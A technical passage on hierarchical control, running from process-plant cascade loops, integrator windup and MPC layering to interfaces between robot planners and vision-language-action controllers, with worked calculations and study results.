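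These benefits depend on the inner loop being much faster. Let τ₁ be the time constant of the upper loop and τ₂ that of the lower loop. Skogestad recommends a ratio τ₁/τ₂ of at least 4 and preferably 10. Other textbooks put the minimum at 4 or 5, and at about 3 or below the loops start to interact and resonate. A short calculation gives the value of 4. If each loop on its own has a first-order response, the behaviour of the two together depends on the roots s of

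τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

The response oscillates if the roots are complex. The roots are real only if τ₁² ≥ 4τ₁τ₂, which means τ₁/τ₂ ≥ 4. The higher figure of 10 leaves room for either loop to change speed as equipment ages or operating conditions shift.

Each additional layer also makes the top of the hierarchy slower. In a distillation column, a product-quality controller may send setpoints to a temperature controller, which sends them to a flow controller, and a controller for a downstream unit may sit above all three. If the flow loop has a time constant of 10 seconds and each layer is 10 times slower than the one below, the top layer has a time constant of 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If each layer is only 4 times slower, the top layer's time constant is 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes. If the top layer is too slow, the engineer can reduce the ratio between layers or tune the flow loop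 to respond faster.

### A supervisor that corrects too early

The reactor's temperature loop has a time constant of 2.5 minutes. When the supervisor raises the setpoint from 80 °C to 85 °C, the temperature after t minutes is

T = 80 + 5 · (1 − e^(−t/2.5))

Suppose the supervisor checks after 2 minutes instead of waiting for its usual hour. The temperature is about 82.75 °C, as it should be by then if the loop is healthy. But the supervisor treats the missing 2.25 °C as a failure and adds it to the setpoint, which becomes 87.25 °C. Because the loop has integral action, it eventually brings the reactor to the new setpoint and holds it there, 2.25 °C too hot and above the 87 °C at which the product degrades.

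A second check may not reveal the mistake. After 4 minutes the temperature is 85.2 °C, which looks like success. If the supervisor stops checking then, the temperature continues to rise to 87.25 °C. If it keeps correcting by the same rule every 2 minutes, the temperature peaks at 86.2 °C after 6 minutes and then swings around 85 °C before settling, because the supervisor issues new corrections before its earlier ones have taken full effect.

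The error shrinks quickly if the supervisor waits longer before its first check:

| Time of first check | Temperature | Apparent shortfall | Setpoint after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 82.75 °C | 2.25 °C | 87.25 °C |
| 5 minutes | 84.32 °C | 0.68 °C | 85.68 °C |
| 10 minutes | 84.91 °C | 0.09 °C | 85.09 °C |
| 25 minutes | 85.00 °C | 0.00 °C | 85.00 °C |

After 10 minutes, or four time constants, the loop has completed 98.2% of its response. The remaining shortfall is smaller than the thermometer's possible error, so the supervisor has no reason to act on it. Waiting 25 minutes, or ten time constants, leaves a margin in case the loop slows down. If fouling halves the effect of the coolant valve and the time constant doubles to 5 minutes, a supervisor that checks after 10 minutes reads 84.32 °C and makes an unnecessary correction of 0.68 °C. After 25 minutes it would read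 84.97 °C.

Waiting also delays the response to a real failure. If the valve has jammed, a supervisor that checks after 10 minutes instead of 2 finds out 8 minutes later. A supervisor with a record of the loop's usual response could compare the reading with the temperature expected at that moment instead of with the final target. At 2 minutes, 82.75 °C would then be normal and 80.5 °C would be a reason to investigate.

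### Saturation and integrator windup

A loop can hold its setpoint only while its valve has room to move. Suppose the cooling water becomes so warm that the coolant valve opens fully and the reactor still stays at 83 °C, 3 °C above its setpoint. The controller's integral term keeps accumulating the error even though the valve cannot open any further, which is called *integrator windup*.

With the earlier gain K of 5% per degree and an integral time τ_I of 10 minutes, the integral term grows by 5 × 3 / 10 = 1.5 percentage points a minute. If the commanded opening was 100% when the valve saturated, it is 190% an hour later. Then the water turns cold and the reactor drops to 77 °C. The proportional term falls by 30 points, which still leaves the command at 160%. If the temperature stayed at 77 °C, the command would take another 40 minutes to fall to 100%, and the valve would stay wide open all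 that time even though the reactor was already too cold.

The standard remedy is to feed the difference between the actual and the commanded opening back into the integrator. If u is the commanded opening, ũ the actual opening and e the temperature error, the integral term u_I changes at the rate

du_I/dt = (K/τ_I) · e + (1/τ_T) · (ũ − u)

where τ_T is a tuning constant called the tracking time. While the valve follows its command, the second part is zero. When the valve saturates, the second part grows until it cancels the first, and the command settles at

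u = u_limit + K · (τ_T/τ_I) · e

If the tracking time τ_T equals the integral time τ_I, the command in the example stops at 115%. The extra 15 points are the proportional response to an error of 3 °C, so the valve starts to close as soon as the temperature returns to the setpoint. With half that tracking time, the command stops at 107.5% and the valve can start to close earlier. Skogestad considers a tracking time of half the integral time reasonable in many cases. If the tracking time is much shorter, measurement noise can move the valve off its limit too soon.

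Windup can spread up the hierarchy. In the cascade described above, a saturated coolant valve prevents the flow from reaching its setpoint. The temperature controller then winds up too, even though its own output, a flow setpoint, has no physical limit. To prevent this, the flow controller can send the actual flow up to the temperature controller whenever the valve saturates, so that the temperature controller's integrator tracks that flow. A controller that a selector has overridden needs the same kind of tracking. MPC above a set of PID loops also needs to account for their saturation, for instance by including the loops in its model.

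Anti-windup limits the after-effects of saturation but does not provide more cooling. Skogestad's main rule for preventing the problem is to pair a valve that may saturate with a variable that can be left uncontrolled. A reactor's temperature can seldom be left uncontrolled, so the engineer may need a second source of cooling, such as a chilled-water valve. There are three common ways to bring this second source into use.

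| Arrangement | How it works in the reactor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Split-range control | One controller opens the ordinary valve first, then the chilled-water valve | Both valves share the same integral time, and the engineer must specify the changeover point |
| Separate controllers | The chilled-water controller has a higher setpoint, such as 82 °C, and acts only when the temperature reaches it | The temperature is temporarily uncontrolled during the changeover |
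| Valve position control | A slower controller opens the chilled-water valve to keep the ordinary valve from exceeding 90% | The plant never uses the last 10% of the ordinary valve |

Saturation in one loop can also destabilise another. In a plant with strong interactions, the effect of a valve on its controlled variable may change sign when a neighbouring loop stops working. A controller with integral action then keeps moving the valve in the wrong direction. To prevent this, engineers calculate a table called the relative gain array from the plant's steady-state responses, and avoid pairing a valve with a variable when their entry is negative.

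### Unreachable setpoints

An upper layer can also cause saturation by sending a setpoint that the equipment cannot reach. If the optimiser sends a setpoint of 70 °C on a day when full cooling can only bring the reactor down to 74 °C, the loop will open the valve fully and keep it open. One remedy is a limiter between the layers, which restricts the size of a setpoint or how quickly it may change. However, a fixed limit may be wrong on some days, because the lowest reachable temperature depends on the cooling water.

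The problem is more subtle when each setpoint can be reached on its own but not all of them at once. Conventional MPC minimises the weighted sum of squared deviations from the setpoints, plus a penalty on moving the valves. Suppose one coolant valve serves two zones of the reactor, zone B is always 6 °C hotter than zone A, and the optimiser sets a target of 80 °C for both. With equal weights, MPC settles at 77 °C in A and 83 °C in B. If B has twice the weight of A, it settles at 76 °C and 82 °C. The control engineer may have chosen those weights to get a smooth response, but they also determine how far each zone ends up from its target.

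If 80 °C is an upper limit for both zones, a selector is a better choice. It passes the higher of the two temperatures to a single controller, which holds B at 80 °C and lets A fall to 74 °C. An unreachable setpoint can be useful with a selector. To maximise production, engineers sometimes give a flow controller a setpoint far above what the plant can deliver, so that a selector always passes the largest flow that the tank levels allow. In both cases, the designer has decided beforehand which target can be missed.

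### When the optimiser and MPC use different models

The optimiser and the MPC beneath it use different models of the plant, so they can predict different results for the same valve movements. Skogestad says it is a misunderstanding to see this as a problem. The MPC follows the optimiser's setpoints, so although the two models may predict different paths to a setpoint, the process still reaches it with integral action.

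That argument assumes that the setpoint is reachable, and the two models may disagree about that. If the optimiser overestimates the available cooling, MPC receives a target it cannot reach and has to compromise as described above. Integral action also cannot correct an error about which setpoint is best. If the optimiser chooses 85 °C and the true optimum is 83 °C, a well-tuned loop will hold 85 °C. This error has to be addressed either by measuring the plant's performance, for instance by varying the setpoint slightly and observing the effect on cost, or by controlling a self-optimising variable, which makes the exact setpoint less important.

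MPC doesn't have integral action automatically, either. Early industrial versions compared the measured output with the model's prediction and added the difference to all future predictions. If the model predicts 85.0 °C and the thermometer reads 84.2 °C, the controller subtracts 0.8 °C from its forecasts and keeps adjusting the valve until the measured temperature is right. This correction assumes that the disturbance shifted the output by a constant amount, so it works badly in slow processes, where a disturbance such as warmer cooling water produces a gradual ramp. The usual solution is to model a slowly accumulating disturbance in the part of MPC that estimates the state of the process.

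A steady-state optimiser has a more basic limitation in batch production, because a batch is never at steady state. The running example is a batch process, so its optimiser might need a dynamic model, and its work would then overlap in time with the supervisor's.

### One large controller or several layers

Economic MPC removes the boundaries altogether. It minimises

J = J_economic + J_control

in one calculation, where J_control penalises abrupt use of the valves, and it sends its results directly to them. It has no setpoints, so no layer can send an unreachable one, and no second model can disagree with the first. In theory, one controller with a perfect model should do at least as well as any set of layers.

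The theory depends heavily on the model. Skogestad objects that economic MPC takes effort to model and tune, is slow, and has poor robustness, so its performance can deteriorate badly when the model is wrong. It also has to assign robustness a monetary value to weigh it against profit. John Doyle supported the robustness objection in 1978 by showing that a controller can combine the best control law with the best estimate of the plant's state and still tolerate almost no error in the model. Skogestad adds that such controllers are usually robust in practice if engineers tune them properly.

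There are fewer direct comparisons than arguments. Skogestad cites a 1996 study by Ricker, who found that separate PID loops handled the constraints of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant, better than nonlinear MPC. Ricker attributed this to the problem having too many competing goals and special cases for a conventional MPC formulation. The result comes from a single benchmark thirty years ago, when computers were far slower, but his explanation concerns the formulation, not computing speed.

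Industrial practice also favours layers. In a 2011 survey of the process industries, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues reported that cascaded PID loops still dominated most applications, although one vendor alone had installed MPC more than 1,000 times. They considered economic MPC a strong future trend but expected engineers to implement it within a hierarchy. Skogestad, a co-author of the survey and a long-standing advocate of simple control elements, writes in the 2025 slides that MPC is still used mostly in refineries and petrochemical plants and that the expected growth never came. Industrial practice shows what companies find worth the effort, which may differ from what would perform best.

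Research on MPC has meanwhile produced many designs between a single controller and a stack of PID loops. Scattolini's 2009 review covers distributed MPC, in which several controllers share the work at the same level, and hierarchical MPC, in which they work at different levels. *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, a later tutorial by Christofides, Scattolini and colleagues, describes the distributed designs. Zhang (2018) argues that a single MPC controller for a large system may perform unacceptably because of the problem's size and the computation and communication it requires, and that such a controller is hard to extend and maintain. Zhang considers hierarchical MPC especially powerful where fast and slow dynamics can be separated. *A hierarchical multirate MPC scheme for interconnected systems* (2017) takes this approach, with layers that run at different rates, and tests it in simulation.

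A chemical plant's measurements usually already arrive in one place, so communication is a weaker reason for splitting the controller there than in, for example, a group of vehicles. Skogestad still considers the modelling effort the main reason. Within a layer, he prefers MPC to separate loops when the variables interact strongly, when several valves must work together to control one variable, or when the controller has advance information about prices or disturbances.

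The case for merging layers is strongest when their time scales overlap. If the inner loop cannot be about four times as fast as the outer one, tuning them one after the other works poorly, because any change in the inner loop also disturbs the outer one. In that case, Skogestad suggests a single controller that receives both measurements, such as the reactor's temperature and its coolant flow, and sets the valve directly. For some simple processes, he would merge MPC with the PID layer. He would combine optimisation, supervision and regulation in one economic MPC only in rarer cases.

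## Connecting a planner to a robot's controller

The reactor's temperature loop gets its target only from the supervisor, as a single number. A robot's planner usually has to send more information, such as which cup to move and where to put it, and the controller that receives it often has its own cameras. The designer has to choose what the planner sends, what observations it receives, when it regains control and what it stores.

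### How 3T's sequencer handled these choices

3T is a three-layer robot architecture that Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*. It joins a planner, a sequencer and a layer of fast feedback programs called *skills*.

In the paper's main example, a repair robot on a space station has to travel to a camera site, attach itself, unload a repaired camera and detach. For each task, the planner selects a stored routine whose success condition matches the intended result. The sequencer then breaks that routine into steps, using whichever method fits the circumstances. To attach to a hull, for instance, the robot uses a magnet if the hull is ferrous and a gripper if it isn't. For each step, the sequencer switches on a set of skills, such as tracking a handle, moving the hand towards it and closing the gripper on contact.

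Along with the skills, the sequencer switches on *event monitors*, which signal when a particular condition holds, such as the docking arm coming within tolerance of the site. A step ends when its event occurs, a timeout expires, or the planner changes the plan. Because the monitors are separate, the skill that moves the arm does not have to detect whether the arm has arrived.

The upper layers receive very little data. Images and sonar readings stay in the skill layer, and the sequencer receives only reports that certain events have occurred. Bonasso and colleagues advise that any routine that needs a whole image should become a skill. When an event occurs, the sequencer stores it as a fact, such as "robot at camera site", and the planner uses the fact to mark the task complete. A robot that searched a laboratory for people in coloured shirts also kept a history of its search so it didn't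 look in the same place twice.

Each layer dealt with the failures it could repair. The robot detected a broken attachment point only when it tried to attach, and the sequencer then chose another point from a list. The planner adjusted the later tasks, and sometimes dropped a move because the new point also suited the next job. If an arm failed, the sequencer substituted the other one. After enough failures the planner abandoned the site, and eventually it abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

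The evidence for 3T is mostly descriptive. A trash-collecting robot that used only the two lower layers picked up hundreds of pieces of trash and ran for several hours without difficulty. The space-station system began as a simulation, and the planner and routines needed almost no changes when the researchers moved them to real robot arms. The main drawback was that engineers had to write every skill, routine and event by hand. A VLA removes much of that work because it accepts ordinary sentences, but then no one has defined when each instruction has been carried out.

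### Options and the control loop

Reinforcement learning has a precise notion of a routine that one layer starts and another carries out. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced it in 1999 and called it an *option*. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, use a version with these main parts:

- a start set, the states in which the option may begin
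- a policy π(a | s), which chooses action a in state s while the option runs
- a stop rule β(s), the probability that the option ends in state s

The option "pick up the red cup" might start whenever the gripper is empty and the cup is within reach. Its policy moves the arm, and the option ends when the gripper is holding the cup off the table. The planner makes one decision per option, however many movements the option takes. The time between decisions therefore varies, which makes the planner's problem a semi-Markov decision process.

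Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a study from Google DeepMind, describe hierarchical VLA systems in similar notation. The planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text and writes text, and the controller is a VLA. If I is the user's instruction, o_t the camera observation at time t and l the command to the controller, the loop is:

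1. Prepare the planner's input, o = mem([φ(o_i)] for all i ≤ t).
2. Draw a command, l ~ π_VLM(l | o, I).
3. Draw and execute actions, a ~ π_VLA(a | o_t, l), until the termination condition β(o_t, t) holds.
4. Return to step 1.

The function φ determines what information the planner receives, mem determines what it retains, and β determines when it regains control. The loop no longer has a start set, so nothing in it tests whether the controller can carry out l from the present state. The planner has to judge this unless the designer adds a separate check, such as a mathematical guarantee that the plan is executable.

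In this study, the planner sends the controller a sentence, l. Other systems send code. In Code as Policies and ProgPrompt, which Park and colleagues cite, a language model translates an instruction into a structured robot program. Still others send *waypoints*, intermediate positions for the robot to pass through, as a path drawn on the camera image, as points in space or as joint angles. A sentence is short and suits any controller trained on language, but it doesn't specify the exact movement. Waypoints specify the movement more closely but take longer to generate, because the planner must produce several numbers for each one. Code can contain loops and conditions, but it depends on functions that someone has already written.

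### What mattered in the DeepMind study

Hu and colleagues tested the loop mainly on a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Short-horizon tasks needed one movement, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Long-horizon tasks needed several, and reasoning tasks used indirect instructions, such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each kind had five tasks, with 200 trials per task and a two-minute limit per trial. With flat control, the VLA received the user's instruction directly, without a planner.

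| System | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Reasoning | Real robot, fruits placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat control | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The naive hierarchy called a planner at fixed intervals, gave it raw images and no memory, and turned off "thinking", the reasoning that a model generates before its answer. It brought no gain on short tasks, where there was little work to divide. The best hierarchy used thinking, a text description of which objects were touching, a detector that recognized when a command was complete, and notes from earlier episodes.

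In simulation, the descriptions and the detector used the simulator's internal state, which a real robot doesn't have. On the real robot, both used only camera images. This version still did far better than flat control, but it beat the naive hierarchy by only three fruits in five trials, which is weak evidence that it's better.

Hu and colleagues separated the components' effects by changing one component at a time in a standard system. This system used Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking as the planner and a 3-billion-parameter VLA as the controller. The planner received the contact descriptions and its last three steps, and regained control every 8 seconds.

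| Component changed | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Flash-Lite, no thinking | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite, thinking | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Planner: Flash, no thinking | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Planner: Flash, thinking (standard) | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner: Pro, thinking | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Controller: 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
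| Controller: 1 billion, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |

Thinking mattered more than the size of the planner. With thinking on, Flash-Lite, the smallest model, scored higher than Pro, the largest, on all three kinds of task. On reasoning tasks, thinking added 17 points to Flash-Lite's score but less than one point to Flash's, which is within the margin of error. Larger planners also showed no steady gain in a second set of experiments, which used different models and a different benchmark. Planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that these tasks require little knowledge that a small model lacks, and that larger planners may matter more with unfamiliar equipment.

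The controller made a larger difference, as the executor did in the cyber-defence experiment. Fine-tuning the controller on demonstrations from the simulator used in the test cut long-horizon success from 41.3% to 7.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of *steerability*, the ability to follow varied commands, including slight rephrasings of a familiar one. They tested this explanation in the second set of experiments by fine-tuning another VLA on a single instruction, and success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. A designer who fine-tunes a controller should therefore test it on commands in the planner's wording as well as on the instructions in the training data.

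These choices can matter even with a better controller. Hu and colleagues replaced the VLA with a scripted controller that performed almost perfectly when it recognised a command and did nothing otherwise. With this controller, the full hierarchy succeeded about 95% of the time on a set of hard long-horizon tasks, but removing parts of the interface could reduce success to nearly zero. The script recognised only certain verbs and nouns, so the result partly reflects how strict it was about wording.

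### When the planner regains control

Hu and colleagues compared three termination conditions. In the first, the planner estimated how long each command would take. In the second, it regained control every 8 seconds. The third used a success detector, a VLM that answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether the robot had completed the command.

| Termination condition | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Reasoning |
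|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Every 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

Estimated durations worked worst on long tasks, probably because a VLA's behaviour is partly random. It may grasp a cup on the first attempt or the third, and the planner can't predict which.

Shorter fixed intervals between calls to the planner generally improved success, but each call takes computing time. Long intervals caused timeouts. In a two-minute trial, a planner that regains control every 30 seconds can issue only four commands, compared with 15 at 8 seconds and 30 at 4 seconds. Hu and colleagues recommend 4 to 8 seconds as a compromise. That range suits short movements of objects that don't move on their own, since the study used static scenes and assumed that the planner's delay did not matter.

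Calling this planner early does less harm than checking the reactor early. The reactor's supervisor mistook a half-finished response for a failure and changed the setpoint. If the planner is called when the arm is halfway to the cup, it can repeat the command, and the arm keeps moving.

The success detector's advantage depends on its accuracy. Hu and colleagues corrupted its answers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, testing false positives and false negatives separately. At 10%, neither kind of error hurt performance, which rose slightly. At higher rates, false positives sharply reduced success, while false negatives had only a moderate effect. A false positive sends the planner on to the next command while the cup is still on the table, whereas a false negative only delays the robot until the next check.

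That tolerance of false negatives may not carry over to a real robot. In the experiment, each error was independent of the one before, so even a detector that missed half of all completions would miss five checks in a row only 3% of the time. On a real robot, an arm that blocks the camera can cause the same miss at every check. Hu and colleagues point out that the command might then run for a very long time, with the same drawback as a long fixed interval. A timeout like the one in 3T would limit the time lost.

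Some systems learn the stop signal instead of using a separate detector. Park and colleagues' controller has an additional output that estimates whether it has finished the current subgoal, and the next subgoal begins when the estimate passes a threshold. They trained it only on successful demonstrations, so it had no examples of failed attempts.

### What the planner sees and remembers

The standard planner in the DeepMind study read a description of the scene as well as the image. Long-horizon success was 38.8% with the image alone and 35.7% when a VLM first described the image in words. Adding the coordinates of a box around each object raised success to 47.9%, and contact information from the simulator raised it to 52.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that VLMs tend to neglect images as tasks become harder, so text helps even when it repeats what the image contains. However, the boxes didn't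 help on reasoning tasks, where success was 68.5% with them and 69.2% with the image alone.

Memory of the current episode made little difference. Planners that received their last step, their last five steps or the whole episode all succeeded on 58% to 60% of long-horizon tasks. Notes from earlier episodes seemed more useful. After ten episodes of a task, a VLM summarised which commands the controller could carry out, and reasoning success rose from 72.6% to 80.3%.

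The long-horizon evidence for these notes is less clear, because the published tables report different scores for the standard system, 52.4% and 58.2%, although the settings should be identical. The system with notes scored 60.0%, clearly above the lower figure but almost the same as the 59.9% of a planner that received only its last step. On reasoning tasks, the best hierarchy and the standard system with a success detector both scored 80.9%. Either the notes did not improve on the detector alone there, or the two tables report the same measurement.

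When a table is in full view, the current image shows most of what the robot has already done, so memory is more useful in tasks where past steps are hard to see. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a household robot on cooking tomatoes and eggs. Salt is almost invisible in the pan, and robots without a planner tended to add it repeatedly or leave it out. None of the four controllers tested without a planner completed the dish in ten trials. With a planner that recorded each finished step, the researchers' own controller succeeded in four of ten. The same planner did not increase the number of successes at making milk tea, which the controller already completed in five of ten trials without it.

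A written record of the robot's progress can be wrong, so Cai and colleagues trained the planner to correct it using the current images. To create training examples, they altered the records in existing demonstrations to lag behind or run ahead of the robot's actual progress.

### A controller that ignores its waypoints

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a controller uses the plan at all. They adapted the VLA π0.5 into a planner and a controller. The planner sends up to seven waypoints, each with a target position, a gripper state and a duration. The controller receives one waypoint at a time, but it also receives the camera images and the user's instruction.

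Their first measure is *sensitivity*. The controller generates each movement from random noise, so its actions vary a little even when its inputs don't. Xie and colleagues used this variation as a unit. With π_L for the controller, q for the waypoint's target position, δ for a change to it, and ε and ε′ for two draws of the noise, the sensitivity is

S = median ‖π_L(q + δ; ε) − π_L(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π_L(q; ε′) − π_L(q; ε)‖

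All other inputs stay the same. The second measure, *utility*, is how much the success rate falls when every target position is replaced with the robot's position at the start of the segment, in effect making the plan an instruction to stay still.

The original controller almost entirely ignored the target positions. Erasing one changed its actions only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise did. Measured the same way, the change was 281% for swapping the main camera image, 158% for swapping the instruction, and 19% for adding four steps to the waypoint's duration. The controller succeeded 91.0% of the time on a simulated set of long tasks, and erasing all the target positions did not lower that rate.

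This happens largely because the images and the instruction in the training demonstrations usually implied a single sensible target, so the controller could learn the right movements without using the waypoint. Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the waypoint directly into every layer of the controller's network, but this made things worse. The distance to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the controller is learning to produce, so the controller could fit its training data by spreading that distance over the available steps, with little use of the images.

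Their remedy, *normalised goal modulation*, lets the waypoint enter through the direct route only early in generating a movement, when the controller sets the movement's rough direction. During training, the researchers also added noise to the target position and hid it 15% of the time, so the controller had to use the images for the final adjustment.

| How the controller receives the waypoint | Sensitivity to target position | Response to images, relative to the original | Success | Fall when targets are erased |
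|---|---|---|---|---|
| As additional input (original) | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Also in every layer, unrestricted | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Also in every layer, restricted | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The controller in the middle row followed the plan closely but failed at most tasks, which shows that sensitivity alone is not enough. Xie and colleagues interpret sensitivity together with the success rate, the utility and the response to images.

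The overall success rate can hide this fault because it doesn't show which information the controller used. The original system scored 91% with a working planner and 91% with a plan to stand still. An engineer who saw only the first number would reasonably conclude that the planner was contributing. The fault would matter when the planner has a reason to depart from what the scene suggests. Suppose there are two identical cups and the planner has learned that the left one is cracked. It sends waypoints to the right-hand cup, but a controller that relies on the image and the instruction may pick up either. A better planner would not help. Xie and colleagues did not test such conflicts, but their erasure test takes little effort to run on any system whose plan can be altered.

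In Hu and colleagues' loop, the controller receives the planner's command but not the user's instruction, so it has fewer ways to bypass the plan. This precaution is sensible but insufficient, because the controller fine-tuned on a single instruction also became less responsive to other commands.

Xie and colleagues also found that the original planner was too slow. It generated a plan one value at a time, which took up to 57 passes through the network in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, each request took 1,266 milliseconds and produced about half a second of movement, so the arms moved 29% of the time. Generating a whole waypoint in each pass reduced the maximum to 8 passes and the request time to 293 milliseconds, so the arms moved 66% of the time. The faster planner also learned to mark the end of a plan, which the original never did. On recordings kept out of training, it marked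 164 of 270 true endings and wrongly marked an ending 30 times.

The evidence for the remedy is narrower than the evidence for the fault. On the real robot, the original system succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, the faster planner in 46, and the faster planner with the remedy in 51. These differences are too small to rank the three. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once and tested the remedy on a single family of models.

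### Learning from failures and predicting outcomes

A controller that follows commands faithfully will also carry out bad ones. Park and colleagues tried to improve the planner's choices by using failed demonstrations, which developers usually discard. These are recordings of unsuccessful attempts by people operating a robot to produce training data. In their plug-insertion task, 218 of 450 demonstrations failed.

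Their planner represents the scene as a list of objects and the relations between them. It proposes several subgoals, predicts the scene after each, and scores each predicted scene by the estimated probability of reaching the goal before an irrecoverable failure. It then searches the resulting tree for the best sequence of subgoals. In training, the target score is 1 for a scene at the goal, 0 for a failed scene, and the next scene's score, slightly reduced, for any other scene.

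| System | Failures in training | Plug insertion: all, unseen variants | Drawer packing: all, unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat controller | No | 47.7%, 26.7% | 67.5%, 57.5% |
| Flat controller | Yes | 30.0%, 11.1% | 50.8%, 42.5% |
| Planner with tree search | No | 50.0%, 28.9% | 66.3%, 52.5% |
| Planner with tree search | Yes | 61.1%, 42.2% | 75.2%, 67.5% |

Without the recordings of failures, the tree search did about as well as the flat controller, so most of the gain came from those recordings. The same recordings made the flat controller worse, at least with the method Park and colleagues used to include them. A planner can use a failure to rule out a path, but a controller that learns by imitation may learn to repeat the failure.

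The planner's scores are more useful for ranking plans than as probabilities. Park and colleagues write that their training formula discourages overestimates, but as published it gives outcomes above the current estimate a weight of 0.7 and outcomes below it a weight of 0.3. A subgoal that leads directly to success half the time and to failure the other half would therefore score

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

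The search is also slow. Widening it from one candidate per step to four raised success on unseen plug insertions from 28.9% to 44.4%, but increased the time from 23.9 to 30.8 seconds. A fifth candidate lowered success to 40.0%. Because the search takes so long, the planner builds its tree once, before the robot moves. Park and colleagues then added a monitor that switches to the next-best plan when the controller's actions become very uncertain. This raised success on unseen drawer packing from 67.5% to 74.0%, but they had to calibrate the monitor by hand for each task.

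Cai and colleagues use a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of an action, to compare subtasks before the robot starts one. When the planner has low confidence in its first proposal, it generates several alternatives. The world model produces an image of the expected scene after each subtask, and another model grades the result from "clearly wrong" to "clearly correct". The system extends the most promising options into longer sequences in the same way, and a final model uses the results to write the next command.

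The clearest test of the predictions was a task in which a robot swaps books until they are in order of height. From starting arrangements absent from the training data, the planner chose the right next step 50.0% of the time without the predictions, 57.5% when it generated several candidates and took the one with the best predicted result, and 74.0% with the full search. Accuracy levelled off as the search grew larger.

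On real robots, the full search raised successes from five to seven out of ten for milk tea, from six to nine for the books, and from five to seven for cleaning a room, or from 16 to 23 out of 30 overall. These are the developers' own tests, and the numbers are small. The check is also limited because the world model predicts only what the robot's head camera would see. It can show that a book will end up in the wrong place, but the pan would look much the same whether or not the robot had already added the salt.

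## Checking that the lower layer can carry out the plan

Cai and colleagues check a subtask by predicting its result with a world model, which is sometimes wrong. A stricter approach is to prove beforehand that the lower layer can carry out every plan that is correct in the planner's simplified model. Researchers have worked out conditions for such proofs for plans made of separate actions and for paths through space.

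### Abstract plans with no concrete version

Planners in the style of ABSTRIPS, an early planning program, save effort by first leaving out some *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before an action can begin. They find a short abstract plan, then *refine* it by inserting actions that make the missing preconditions true. This always works if the hierarchy has the *downward refinement property*, which Bacchus and Yang (1991) defined in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has this property if, for any problem with a concrete solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without changing the abstract plan.

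Suppose a delivery robot must take a trolley to a hospital ward, and two corridors lead there. The abstract model omits two preconditions: the door in the corridor must be open, and the trolley must fit through it. The planner proposes "collect the trolley, take corridor A, deliver the trolley". If the door in corridor A is locked but the key hangs nearby, the planner adds "fetch the key" and "unlock the door", and the plan works. If the doorway is 0.80 m wide and the trolley is 0.90 m wide, no added action helps, because the robot cannot change either width. The planner then has to *backtrack* by discarding the abstract plan and trying corridor B.

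The designer can prevent this failure by keeping door widths in the abstract model and leaving out only preconditions that the robot can always bring about itself. Bacchus and Yang also give conditions that guarantee the property, and a program can check them quickly from the action descriptions. A hierarchy that fails the check may still have the property.

Bacchus and Yang say in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that few hierarchies have the downward refinement property in practice, and they calculate how much more searching is needed without it. Suppose the planner has three actions to choose from at each step and the concrete plan has nine steps. A direct search may have to examine 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences. A hierarchical planner first searches for an abstract plan of three actions, which takes 3³ = 27 sequences, and then fills three gaps with three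 actions each, which takes another 81, for a total of 108.

That saving requires the gaps to be independent. If two of them interact, the planner must search for six actions together, which means 729 sequences instead of 54. The saving also requires the abstract plan to be refinable, because trying to fill the gaps in an unrefinable plan can waste work. Bacchus and Yang let p be the probability that the planner can refine a plan to the next level down. The downward refinement property holds when p = 1. In their experiments with two planning programs, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract plans were refinable, and sometimes made it less efficient when they weren't.

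The same model, in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, predicts a phase boundary at which abstraction brings no benefit. A deep hierarchy in which every plan has two possible refinements illustrates this. If p is 0.2, the planner usually exhausts a dead end quickly, after working through an average of only 1.7 refinable plans. If p is 0.9, only about 1% of refinable plans are dead ends. But if p is 0.5, a dead end can continue through many levels, and the average work the planner wastes on it grows with the number of levels.

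A designer can estimate p by running the planner on sample tasks and counting how many abstract plans it refines. Bacchus and Yang's program, Highpoint, similarly uses information from a testing phase to improve a hierarchy from an earlier program. The resulting hierarchies made planning significantly more efficient.

### A bound on the distance from the path

How closely a robot can follow a path is a matter of degree, unlike whether it fits through a door. Planners often treat the robot as a point that can change velocity instantly, but the real machine lags behind, so the useful guarantee is a limit on how far the robot can get from that point.

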